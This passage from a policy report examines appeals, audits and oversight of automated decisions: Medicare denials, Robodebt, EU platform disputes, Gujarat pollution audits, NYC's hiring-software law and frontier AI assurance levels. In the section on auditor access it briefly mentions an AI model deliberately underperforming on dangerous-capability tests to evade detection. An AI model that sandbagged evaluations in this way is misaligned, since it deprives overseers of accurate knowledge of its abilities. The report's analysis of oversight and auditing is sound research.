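A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. The original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. KFF also points out that an insurer may prefer to reverse its own denial, because losing before the independent reviewer lowers the plan's public quality rating.

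The best estimate of the error rate comes from older data in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Experts examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some cases, the insurer had added its own condition, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. In others, it had asked for more documents although the file already contained enough.

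The same inspectors had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials people appealed between 2014 and 2016. Using that figure as the error rate for all denials would overestimate it nearly sixfold. Appeals also missed many wrong denials. In 2018, insurers denied 1.5 million requests and reversed about 86,000 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of denials were wrong that year too, 195,000 were wrong, and appeals corrected fewer than half of them even if every reversal was deserved.

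### Robodebt

Appeals can also correct individual decisions for years while an agency keeps making the same mistake. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation and no machine learning. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the Department of Human Services compared benefit recipients' reported income with the tax office's annual figures. Where the two differed, the department could spread the annual figure evenly over the year and reclaim any benefit that the resulting income seemed to rule out.

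Suppose a student received a benefit for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then found a job and earned A$26,000 over the other 13. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If each dollar above A$200 reduces the benefit by 50 cents (an invented rule), she appears to owe A$400 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,200 in total, when she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the later inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students.

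The method also shifted the burden of proof. The department normally needed evidence that a debt existed, but under Robodebt it relied on the average unless the recipient produced pay slips that disproved it. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled repeatedly that recipients had no duty to produce this proof and that averaging was insufficient evidence of a debt, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

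These rulings cancelled debts but did not stop the scheme, because the department could accept defeat in one case and keep using averaging in all the others. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, which found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, but the department never appealed. Carney told the inquiry that this was unusual, because the department had always been quick to appeal when a major policy was at stake.

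Each time the department lost, it therefore lost only one debt, while an appeal would have put the whole scheme at risk. Feedback within the department was also poor. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she never read an important 2017 ruling against the debts. The scheme continued until 2019, when the Federal Court found it unlawful. The government had by then wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each (The New Daily, 2023).

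The tribunal was independent and reached the right answer early, so better hearings would not have helped much. The recommendations in the *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal mostly with other steps in the appeals process. Under them, the agency would not pursue a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows this. Officials would identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior staff, and the tribunal would publish first-tier decisions that raise significant legal points. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle.

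### Disputes with social media platforms

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send users statements of reasons and lets users appeal to an outside body. National regulators certify these out-of-court dispute settlement bodies. Hughes (2026), who runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, notes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* that they must charge users nothing or a nominal fee, and that their decisions do not bind the platforms. The platforms cover the costs, so the price need not deter users from appealing over a deleted post.

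Most complaints never reach the outside bodies. Users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30%, according to European Commission figures reported by Pingen (2026) in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, counted only tens of thousands of eligible disputes across the five bodies that had published reports. One of these, the Berlin-based User Rights, received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of those because the dispute fell outside the law's scope.

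User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, partly because platforms cooperated poorly. When platforms were supposed to hand over a restricted post for review, User Rights lacked information in 66% of its decisions, and it decided nearly all of those for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe could not see the content in more than 7,000 of its decisions. In the 3,000 where it could, it sided with the user 59% of the time.

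Users who won their appeals often saw no change in the platform's decision. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in 64.9% of cases overall, nearly 90% of those against TikTok and about 13% of those against Meta. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more. Appeals Centre Europe named YouTube the least cooperative platform, but YouTube objected that the centre had not reviewed all the flagged content, according to The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*.

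A benefits office could adopt the default rule, under which a claimant wins her appeal if the office can't produce the record of how it decided to refuse her claim. The office would then have a strong reason to keep its logs for as long as people can appeal, but only if it has to follow the appeal decision.

### People who do not appeal

People cannot challenge an AI decision they don't know about. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. One of its examples is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A flagged worker might argue with a manager for months without learning that the accusation came from software. The committee also found that no single body coordinates the many regulators involved, so some people who are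 harmed will get no redress.

The committee lists the lack of an effective remedy and the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. These problems compound each other. If the example office's reviewers catch 1,400 errors and appeals then correct 8% of the remaining 600, 552 people still have a wrong decision. The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator, which could act without waiting for a complaint. Its conclusions draw on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, which are good evidence that the gaps exist but don't show how many people are affected.

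Claimants who appeal are unlikely to be typical of those wronged. Suppose half of the office's 2,000 wronged claimants have time, confidence and someone to help them, and 18% of that half appeal, compared with 2% of the other half. The overall appeal rate is still one in ten, but 144 of the 160 corrections go to the first group and 16 to the second. Under Robodebt, some recipients could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. An office that learned about its errors only from appeals would mostly correct those affecting people with time, confidence and help.

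People who are ill or have no income may also give up a good case because they can't wait for the result. In the United States, initial denials delayed patients' care after a hospital stay by an average of five to six days, and many of these patients pay a daily charge while they remain in hospital.

### Making appeals reach more errors

In Medicare Advantage, denials that insurers uphold on appeal go automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in that market. They reversed 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Neither of those markets has automatic referral. The inspectors suggest that insurers review a case more carefully when an outsider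 will see it next. That is plausible, but the markets also differ in their patients and services. The 67% covers only the largest insurers' non-urgent requests, so it does not show that success rates have fallen since 2024.

This kind of referral starts only after someone appeals, so it doesn't help people who never file. The office could instead send every refusal to an independent reviewer. At $180 each, 50,000 reviews would cost $9 million, and if reviewers corrected 80% of the errors, each correction would cost about $5,600. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth its cost, review would be justified if a refusal had at least a 15% chance of being wrong when an error costs $1,500, but only about a 1.1% chance when an error costs $20,000. Automatic review therefore makes sense for the most serious refusals, such as those that end a family's only income.

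Free representation helps people who would otherwise not appeal, or would present their case badly. Suppose that paying $500 for an adviser in each case raises the share of wronged people who appeal from 10% to 30%, and their success rate from 80% to 90%. Appeals would then correct 540 errors instead of 160. If the number of hopeless appeals stayed the same, the total cost would rise from $122,000 to about $734,000, or about $1,600 for each additional error corrected. That is slightly too much if an error costs $1,500, but well worth paying if it costs $20,000. The cost would be lower if advisers turned away hopeless cases. Advisers can also spot patterns across clients. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider the public-interest work of legal aid and community legal centres when deciding their funding.

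Group claims suit errors that are small for each person but large in total. In the earlier example, the AI misread one employer's pay slips and underpaid 900 claimants by $300 each. Few people would spend ten hours on an appeal for $300, but one claim on behalf of all 900 would be worth $270,000. A class action by Robodebt's victims led to a settlement of A$1.2 billion in 2020, far more than separate tribunal cases had achieved, but about five years after the scheme began. Group claims need lawyers, a shared cause and someone who has noticed it, so they are better for compensating people than for catching errors early.

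The most promising fix is to require the office to recheck similar cases after a successful appeal. If 1% of the 900 underpaid claimants appealed, about seven of the nine would win. One win would be enough to reveal the misread pay slips, and rechecking the other 899 cases at $30 each would cost about $27,000, a tenth of the money at stake. The office would need to be able to search its records by employer and software version. After each appeal it lost, someone would also need to check whether the cause was a mistake in one case or a fault in the system.

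When an agency loses a case on a point of law, the duty could be either to appeal in public within a fixed time or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. Under such a rule, the Australian department could not have kept quietly losing cases. A mistaken ruling could spread to thousands of cases, so the agency should be able to leave the other decisions unchanged while a higher tribunal considers the appeal, provided that it stops collecting the disputed debts during that time.

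## Audits of AI systems by independent bodies

In an independent audit, people who did not build or run a system or organisation examine it against stated criteria and report their findings. An audit can start without a complaint, unlike an appeal, which starts when one person objects to one decision. Suppose the example office's AI misreads one employer's pay slips and none of the 900 underpaid claimants appeals. An auditor can still discover the fault by taking a random sample of cases and deciding them again from the original documents.

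### The parts of an audit

An audit needs a criterion, access, a sample, a finding, publication and a consequence. A failure in any one of them can make the whole exercise useless:

| Part | At the example office | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | No more than 1.5% of the AI's decisions are wrong | The criterion asks only whether the office has an oversight policy |
| Access | Claim files, AI outputs, reviewers' records and the developer's settings | The auditor sees only what the office chooses to show |
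| Sample | 1,000 decisions, which the auditor draws at random | The office picks the cases |
| Finding | 2% were wrong, and nine of the errors involved one employer's pay slips | The auditor softens the wording to keep the client |
| Publication | A public report without personal data | Only the office's managers read it |
| Consequence | The office must recheck similar cases and fix the fault | Nobody has to act on the report |

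Many audits use a weak criterion for passing. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that audits under this standard examine whether management processes exist, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI are certified. A benefits office could pass a similar audit of its oversight policy even if its reviewers caught only 20% of errors.

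Deciding the 1,000 sampled cases again would cost $60,000 at the office's own rates if each takes an hour. Examining the records and writing the report might bring the total to $150,000, or 5% of the cost of checking every decision. The audit itself would correct only the 20 or so errors in the sample, so nearly all of its value depends on whether the office then rechecks similar cases, just as it should after losing an appeal.

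### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most audit markets, the organisation under examination hires and pays the auditor. An auditor who writes a critical report may lose the client, and one known for leniency may gain others. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996.

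Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams needed technical degrees and new certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

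The researchers randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

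Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in the narrow range just below the limit, compared with only 19% in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

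The plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the experimenters' own research network, puts the fall in emissions at 28%. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. They had reason to worry about honest reports, because the regulator punished large violations most severely and had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

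The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each rule contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $30,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five years. A critical report that raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points then costs the auditor $75,000 on average. If somebody rechecks one audit in five and always detects a false report, the penalty must exceed $375,000 to make an honest report more profitable than a false one. When a regulator assigns the auditor, the auditor doesn't lose future business by writing a critical report, so a much smaller penalty is enough unless the client offers a bribe.

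In 2015 Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. The fall in pollution was measured in the trial, not in the statewide scheme.

Companies that choose their own AI auditors create the same conflict of interest, so random assignment and fixed fees are promising for AI too. However, some specialised AI fields may have only two or three audit firms to assign, while Gujarat had more than 30 certified firms available each year. Repeat measurement is harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a second engineer could take the same reading at the same outlet and compare it with a numerical limit. An auditor of the example office could come close to this by deciding the same claim files again. But two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture, and an AI system may change between the audit and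 the repeat.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, but several parts of the law are weak. Since July 2023, employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

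The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and of different races or ethnicities. For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose the software advances 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a common test in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

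The ratio is easy to calculate and easy for a second auditor to check, but it only compares selection rates. Software that rejected applicants at random would score close to 1 in large groups. In small groups the ratio is unstable. If a group has only 20 members and the highest selection rate is 40%, one extra rejection lowers its ratio by 0.125. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also point to problems with the reliability of the data and the range of people it covers. They work for an audit firm that sells software for complying with the law.

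An accurate overall impact ratio can hide differences within the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. At the shortlisting stage, however, the ratio was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs, gaps that an audit of the software's overall results would have missed. They arose from several sources together, including the keywords staff chose, the platform's filters and the employers' choices.

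An employer also can't tell from a failing ratio which applicants to reconsider. The employer could rank them by the score shifts that Barach measured. On the census data, reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the applicants whom the software had rejected because of traits such as sex, race and age, while choosing cases by group membership found 6%. The test counted only harm from traits that Barach had listed in advance, so it would miss discrimination through an unlisted factor.

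The greatest weakness of Local Law 144 is that employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether their tools do so. An employer can skip the audit by saying that its recruiters make the real decisions. The word "solely" in the GDPR creates a similar problem, but under Local Law 144 nobody outside the company may ever learn that it uses the software.

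In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for audits posted by 391 employers. According to *Applied and Filtered*, only 5% had posted one, and nearly all of the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Some of the other 95% may have used no tool covered by the law, so the missing audits don't prove that they broke it. The posted results are also weak evidence of how fair hiring software is in general, since an employer with a poor result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply and not post it.

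The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did little to resolve this uncertainty. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's elected financial watchdog, called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one. In a summary reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller added that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

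A better law could require every large employer to file a short yearly statement of which hiring software it uses, even if it uses none. A missing audit would then be visible, and a false statement would be an offence that the city could investigate. The city could also assign auditors and have a second firm recalculate some of the ratios, as Gujarat's regulator did with pollution readings.

### How banks check their own models

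Organisations can also have their own staff challenge an AI system, provided those staff did not build it. American banks have long done this for models such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The Federal Reserve and another bank regulator called the practice model validation in guidance they issued in 2011. Validators check whether a model's theory and data suit its purpose, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 4% did, the validators would record the problem and ask the model's owner to explain or fix it.

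The 2011 guidance called for validators with the independence, skill and standing to make developers listen. Validators are still bank employees, so they are less independent than an outsider assigned by a regulator. But they can follow a model all year, while an outside auditor may see it for only a few weeks. Government bank examiners can also inspect the validators' work. Validators keep a log of problems, which a later auditor can use to check whether the bank fixed them.

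When the regulators revised the guidance in 2026, they excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. *Comprehension Audits* quotes the exclusion, which describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can still validate a language model that reads pay slips, but this guidance no longer sets out what its supervisors expect.

It is also harder to check the decisions of such systems against later events. A lender can see whether a borrower defaults, but an AI agent that handles complaints can go wrong in many ways that nobody records. Validators would need evidence like the random checks described earlier for the benefits office.

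### Audits by government bodies

Government auditors can examine public agencies without depending on them for future business. An audit team inside an agency knows the benefit rules and can get the files quickly, but it reports to the managers who chose the system. In the United States, an inspector general works within a government department but has separate staff and also reports to Congress. When health inspectors had experts re-examine 250 insurance denials, they chose the sample themselves and published the share that were wrong. Neither the insurers nor the patients could have worked out that figure.

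The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and can compare AI use across many agencies. A central office in the executive branch could hold all agencies to one standard and would be better placed to stop a system before launch. However, it might face political pressure to approve systems that the government wants.

The New York State Comptroller has audited government use of AI as well as the enforcement of Local Law 144. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports on a review of New York City's systems. One concern was that the city relied on agencies to report the AI tools they used, a weakness also found in public registers of algorithms. The city's technology office replied that its latest yearly report had documented a record number of tools. A year earlier, the Comptroller had found that the state government lacked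 an effective AI governance framework for its agencies.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes giving audits a formal role in American courts. When someone challenges an agency's decision, judges often lack the expertise to examine the technical reasoning, so they check whether the agency followed the right procedure. Under Caputo's "deference to audit", they would check whether the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule a system applied, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure.

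One audit can serve many decisions, so relying on audits could cost less than having judges examine the technology in every case. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". At $150,000 per audit, the figure assumed for the example office, auditing all 445 once would cost about $67 million. But a court that deferred to a weak audit would make a faulty system harder to challenge. Before adopting Caputo's standard, courts would need some assurance that agencies could not choose lenient auditors.

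Government auditors also need protection from the officials they criticise. Caputo notes that the US Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. It would now be harder for Congress to set up an executive-branch AI audit agency that the president could not control. The GAO is part of the legislative branch, so it can more safely conduct audits that may embarrass the government.

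### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

Audits of benefits systems examine decisions about people, while audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models examine whether they have controlled much larger dangers, such as their models helping criminals carry out cyberattacks or being stolen. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors use non-public information to verify these companies' claims about safety and security. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and could gain from greater demand for them.

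Some argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. The company may run an internal version with fewer restrictions than the product the auditor tested, or connect the tested model to a new tool the following week. Strong protection for the public product does little good if thieves can copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from another server.

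The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is:

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
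| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal records and staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any area | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
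| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates highly uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of such models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report, and they count that review among the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but both dates depended on technology that did not yet exist.

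The levels help readers avoid concluding too much from a favourable report. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no reliable ability to assist with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding does not rule out a secret model or an ability that more skilful testing would reveal. An AAL-2 auditor can repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether it followed its release procedure, but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the audit team.

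Audit findings may become outdated within days because companies change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to specify the conditions under which each finding holds, such as the model version and safety settings, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Annual reviews could cover matters that change slowly, such as management, and software could monitor the product's behaviour for changes.

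### Deep access without leaks

An auditor who can only send questions to a model and read the answers has black-box access. White-box access also includes the model's weights and internal calculations. More access helps an auditor detect, for example, a model that deliberately performs badly on tests of dangerous abilities. More access also increases the risk of leaks. Stolen weights could let a criminal run the model without its safeguards, and an auditor who works for several competitors could accidentally pass on trade secrets.

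Companies considering a merger already handle similar risks by having a small team examine confidential files in a closed environment. The team takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, with different people examining different parts. The closed environment also has to protect the auditor's tests from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have tried software that keeps both sides' material private, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

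The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit who sees information than to withhold it from every auditor. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors can. They would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. This protects trade secrets, but readers then depend heavily on the auditor's honesty, so how the auditor is paid matters more.

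### A small pool of experts

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most capable models. METR has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and yearly funding of £66 million.

Three hundred specialists may be enough for basic audits. If an AAL-2 audit took ten specialists six months, they could complete 60 a year working on nothing else. But if AAL-3 required 30 specialists at each company all year, the same 300 could cover only ten companies. If audit requirements grew faster than the profession, auditors would have an incentive to approve companies after a superficial look.

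The small pool also makes independence harder. In other professions, a client that provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may threaten the firm's independence. An AI auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each. Many experts have also worked for the leading developers or own shares in them, and excluding all these experts would leave too few people with the necessary skills.

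Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor would own no shares directly in the company under audit, but recent employees of AI companies could still help with narrow technical tasks. Everyone involved would disclose their shareholdings. This is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but it works only if the lead auditor knows enough to question what the specialists say.

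Changing who pays would reduce the pressure more directly. Insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on how they work, but they mention that a small levy could support many more audits. They estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so annual audits of ten developers at that level would cost at least $10 million a year.

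The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard with a checklist that evaluators can use to show they had basic independence, access and freedom to report. The standard covers conflicts of interest, requires that payment not depend on the result, and lets evaluators choose their own methods. However, *Comprehension Audits* points out that it does not require access to a company's development process, its software code or the people who build the systems. An evaluator can therefore meet the standard without being able to say how carefully the company works.

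### Promises, laws and licences

Most outside evaluation of AI systems has been voluntary, and developers can influence when it happens and what evaluators publish. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test their models, as far as they can find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. At the end of 2025, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

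In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies allow outside evaluators to work inside them. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could see systems long before release. This matters because recent serious incidents at both companies involved unreleased models, according to *Comprehension Audits*. The evaluators could also test whether employees understand the work they approve.

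Evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to share its assumptions or avoid conflict with people they see as colleagues. Regular rotation would help with this. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also end the arrangement, but a contract that prevented early dismissal would make that harder. A public notice whenever a company restricted an evaluator's access would also alert outsiders to the change.

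Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk little more than bad publicity.

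Two California bills from 2025 proposed more formal arrangements. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report misconduct by auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers.

*Comprehension Audits* cites a similar but broader proposal by Hadfield and Clark (2026), who want governments to require developers to submit to government-licensed private regulators, which would verify whether developers comply. These regulators could pay higher salaries than a government agency and hire scarce experts more easily. The government could withdraw the licence of a regulator that did poor work.

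If developers could choose their regulator, however, they would have the same reason to prefer a lenient one as the plants in Gujarat had. The government could instead assign regulators at random and have a second team repeat part of their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. If only a few organisations were qualified, though, the government might hesitate to withdraw a regulator's licence, because the others might be unable to take over its work.

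## Testing whether the people in charge understand their systems

An audit can find that an AI system works well even if nobody in charge of it could explain why, or would notice if it stopped working well. At the example office, the manager who approves software updates might sign off on each one because the vendor's tests passed. If a claimant with two employers then gets the wrong benefit, the manager can't say whether the update changed how the system adds up income.

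A caseworker can check the software's answer against a claimant's pay slips. Someone who approves the software itself rarely has an independent answer to check against, so the approval depends much more on understanding the software.

AI developers have this problem on a larger scale. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, called for a rule that no AI system may copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, who wrote the paper, argue that this approval is meaningless if the people giving it don't understand what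 they are approving.

### A minimum of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". This is the least understanding of a task that a person must keep in order to oversee it meaningfully while AI does much of the work. The threshold depends on the field and the person's role, and it consists of three capacities. Strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. A benefits office could test them like this:

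| Capacity | What the person can do | Possible test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Find errors in an answer that looks plausible | Find the wrong income figure in a closed file |
| Reconstruction | Rebuild the reasoning when the system fails | Work out the benefit from the pay slips and explain each step |
| Boundary awareness | Recognise when a case should stop or go to someone else | Notice that a month's pay slips are missing and ask for them |

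Lin and colleagues' threshold concerns what people could do if the AI's recommendation were wrong or missing, whereas automation bias describes how people behave when they have a recommendation. A reviewer may often question the AI today and still, over the next few years, lose the ability to work out a case. The threshold requires less than full manual skill. A programmer need not remember exact commands, but must be able to reason about how a program can fail.

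The tests exclude AI help because a good assistant can supply convincing answers about work that a person doesn't understand. Lin and colleagues suggest asking programmers to diagnose bugs that the examiner has inserted, and doctors to review patient charts that contain deliberate errors. If staff fall below the threshold, the institution should change how they work with the AI, narrow their role, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to people who can handle it. Leaving the responsibility with staff who can't understand the system would only give the institution someone to blame.

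Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually, because nobody notices what people have forgotten while the AI is right, and an unusual failure then exposes all of it at once. This is plausible, but they don't show that the collapse is sudden or measure the threshold at which it happens. An institution therefore has to choose its own pass mark for each job. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) give the example of a materials scientist and a community representative, who can each understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things.

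Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't specify how well overseers must understand a system. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance. A checklist might include whether the overseer has had adequate training. An empirical test would measure how often overseers detect wrong outputs and correctly override them while monitoring the system for a set time. The checklist is cheaper, but an office could complete it without learning whether the training worked.

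Testing need not be expensive. If the example office's 30 reviewers each took a two-hour test twice a year, the staff time would cost $7,200, plus the cost of preparing the tests. Planted cases already measure verification during ordinary work, so the tests could focus on the other two capacities.

### An experiment with programmers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less about their work when AI helps them do it. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Both groups had instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts behind the package, reading code and finding errors in it.

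The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap equals 0.74 standard deviations, usually considered a medium to large effect. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in 100 such experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could easily be due to chance.

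The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors without AI probably taught the first group more.

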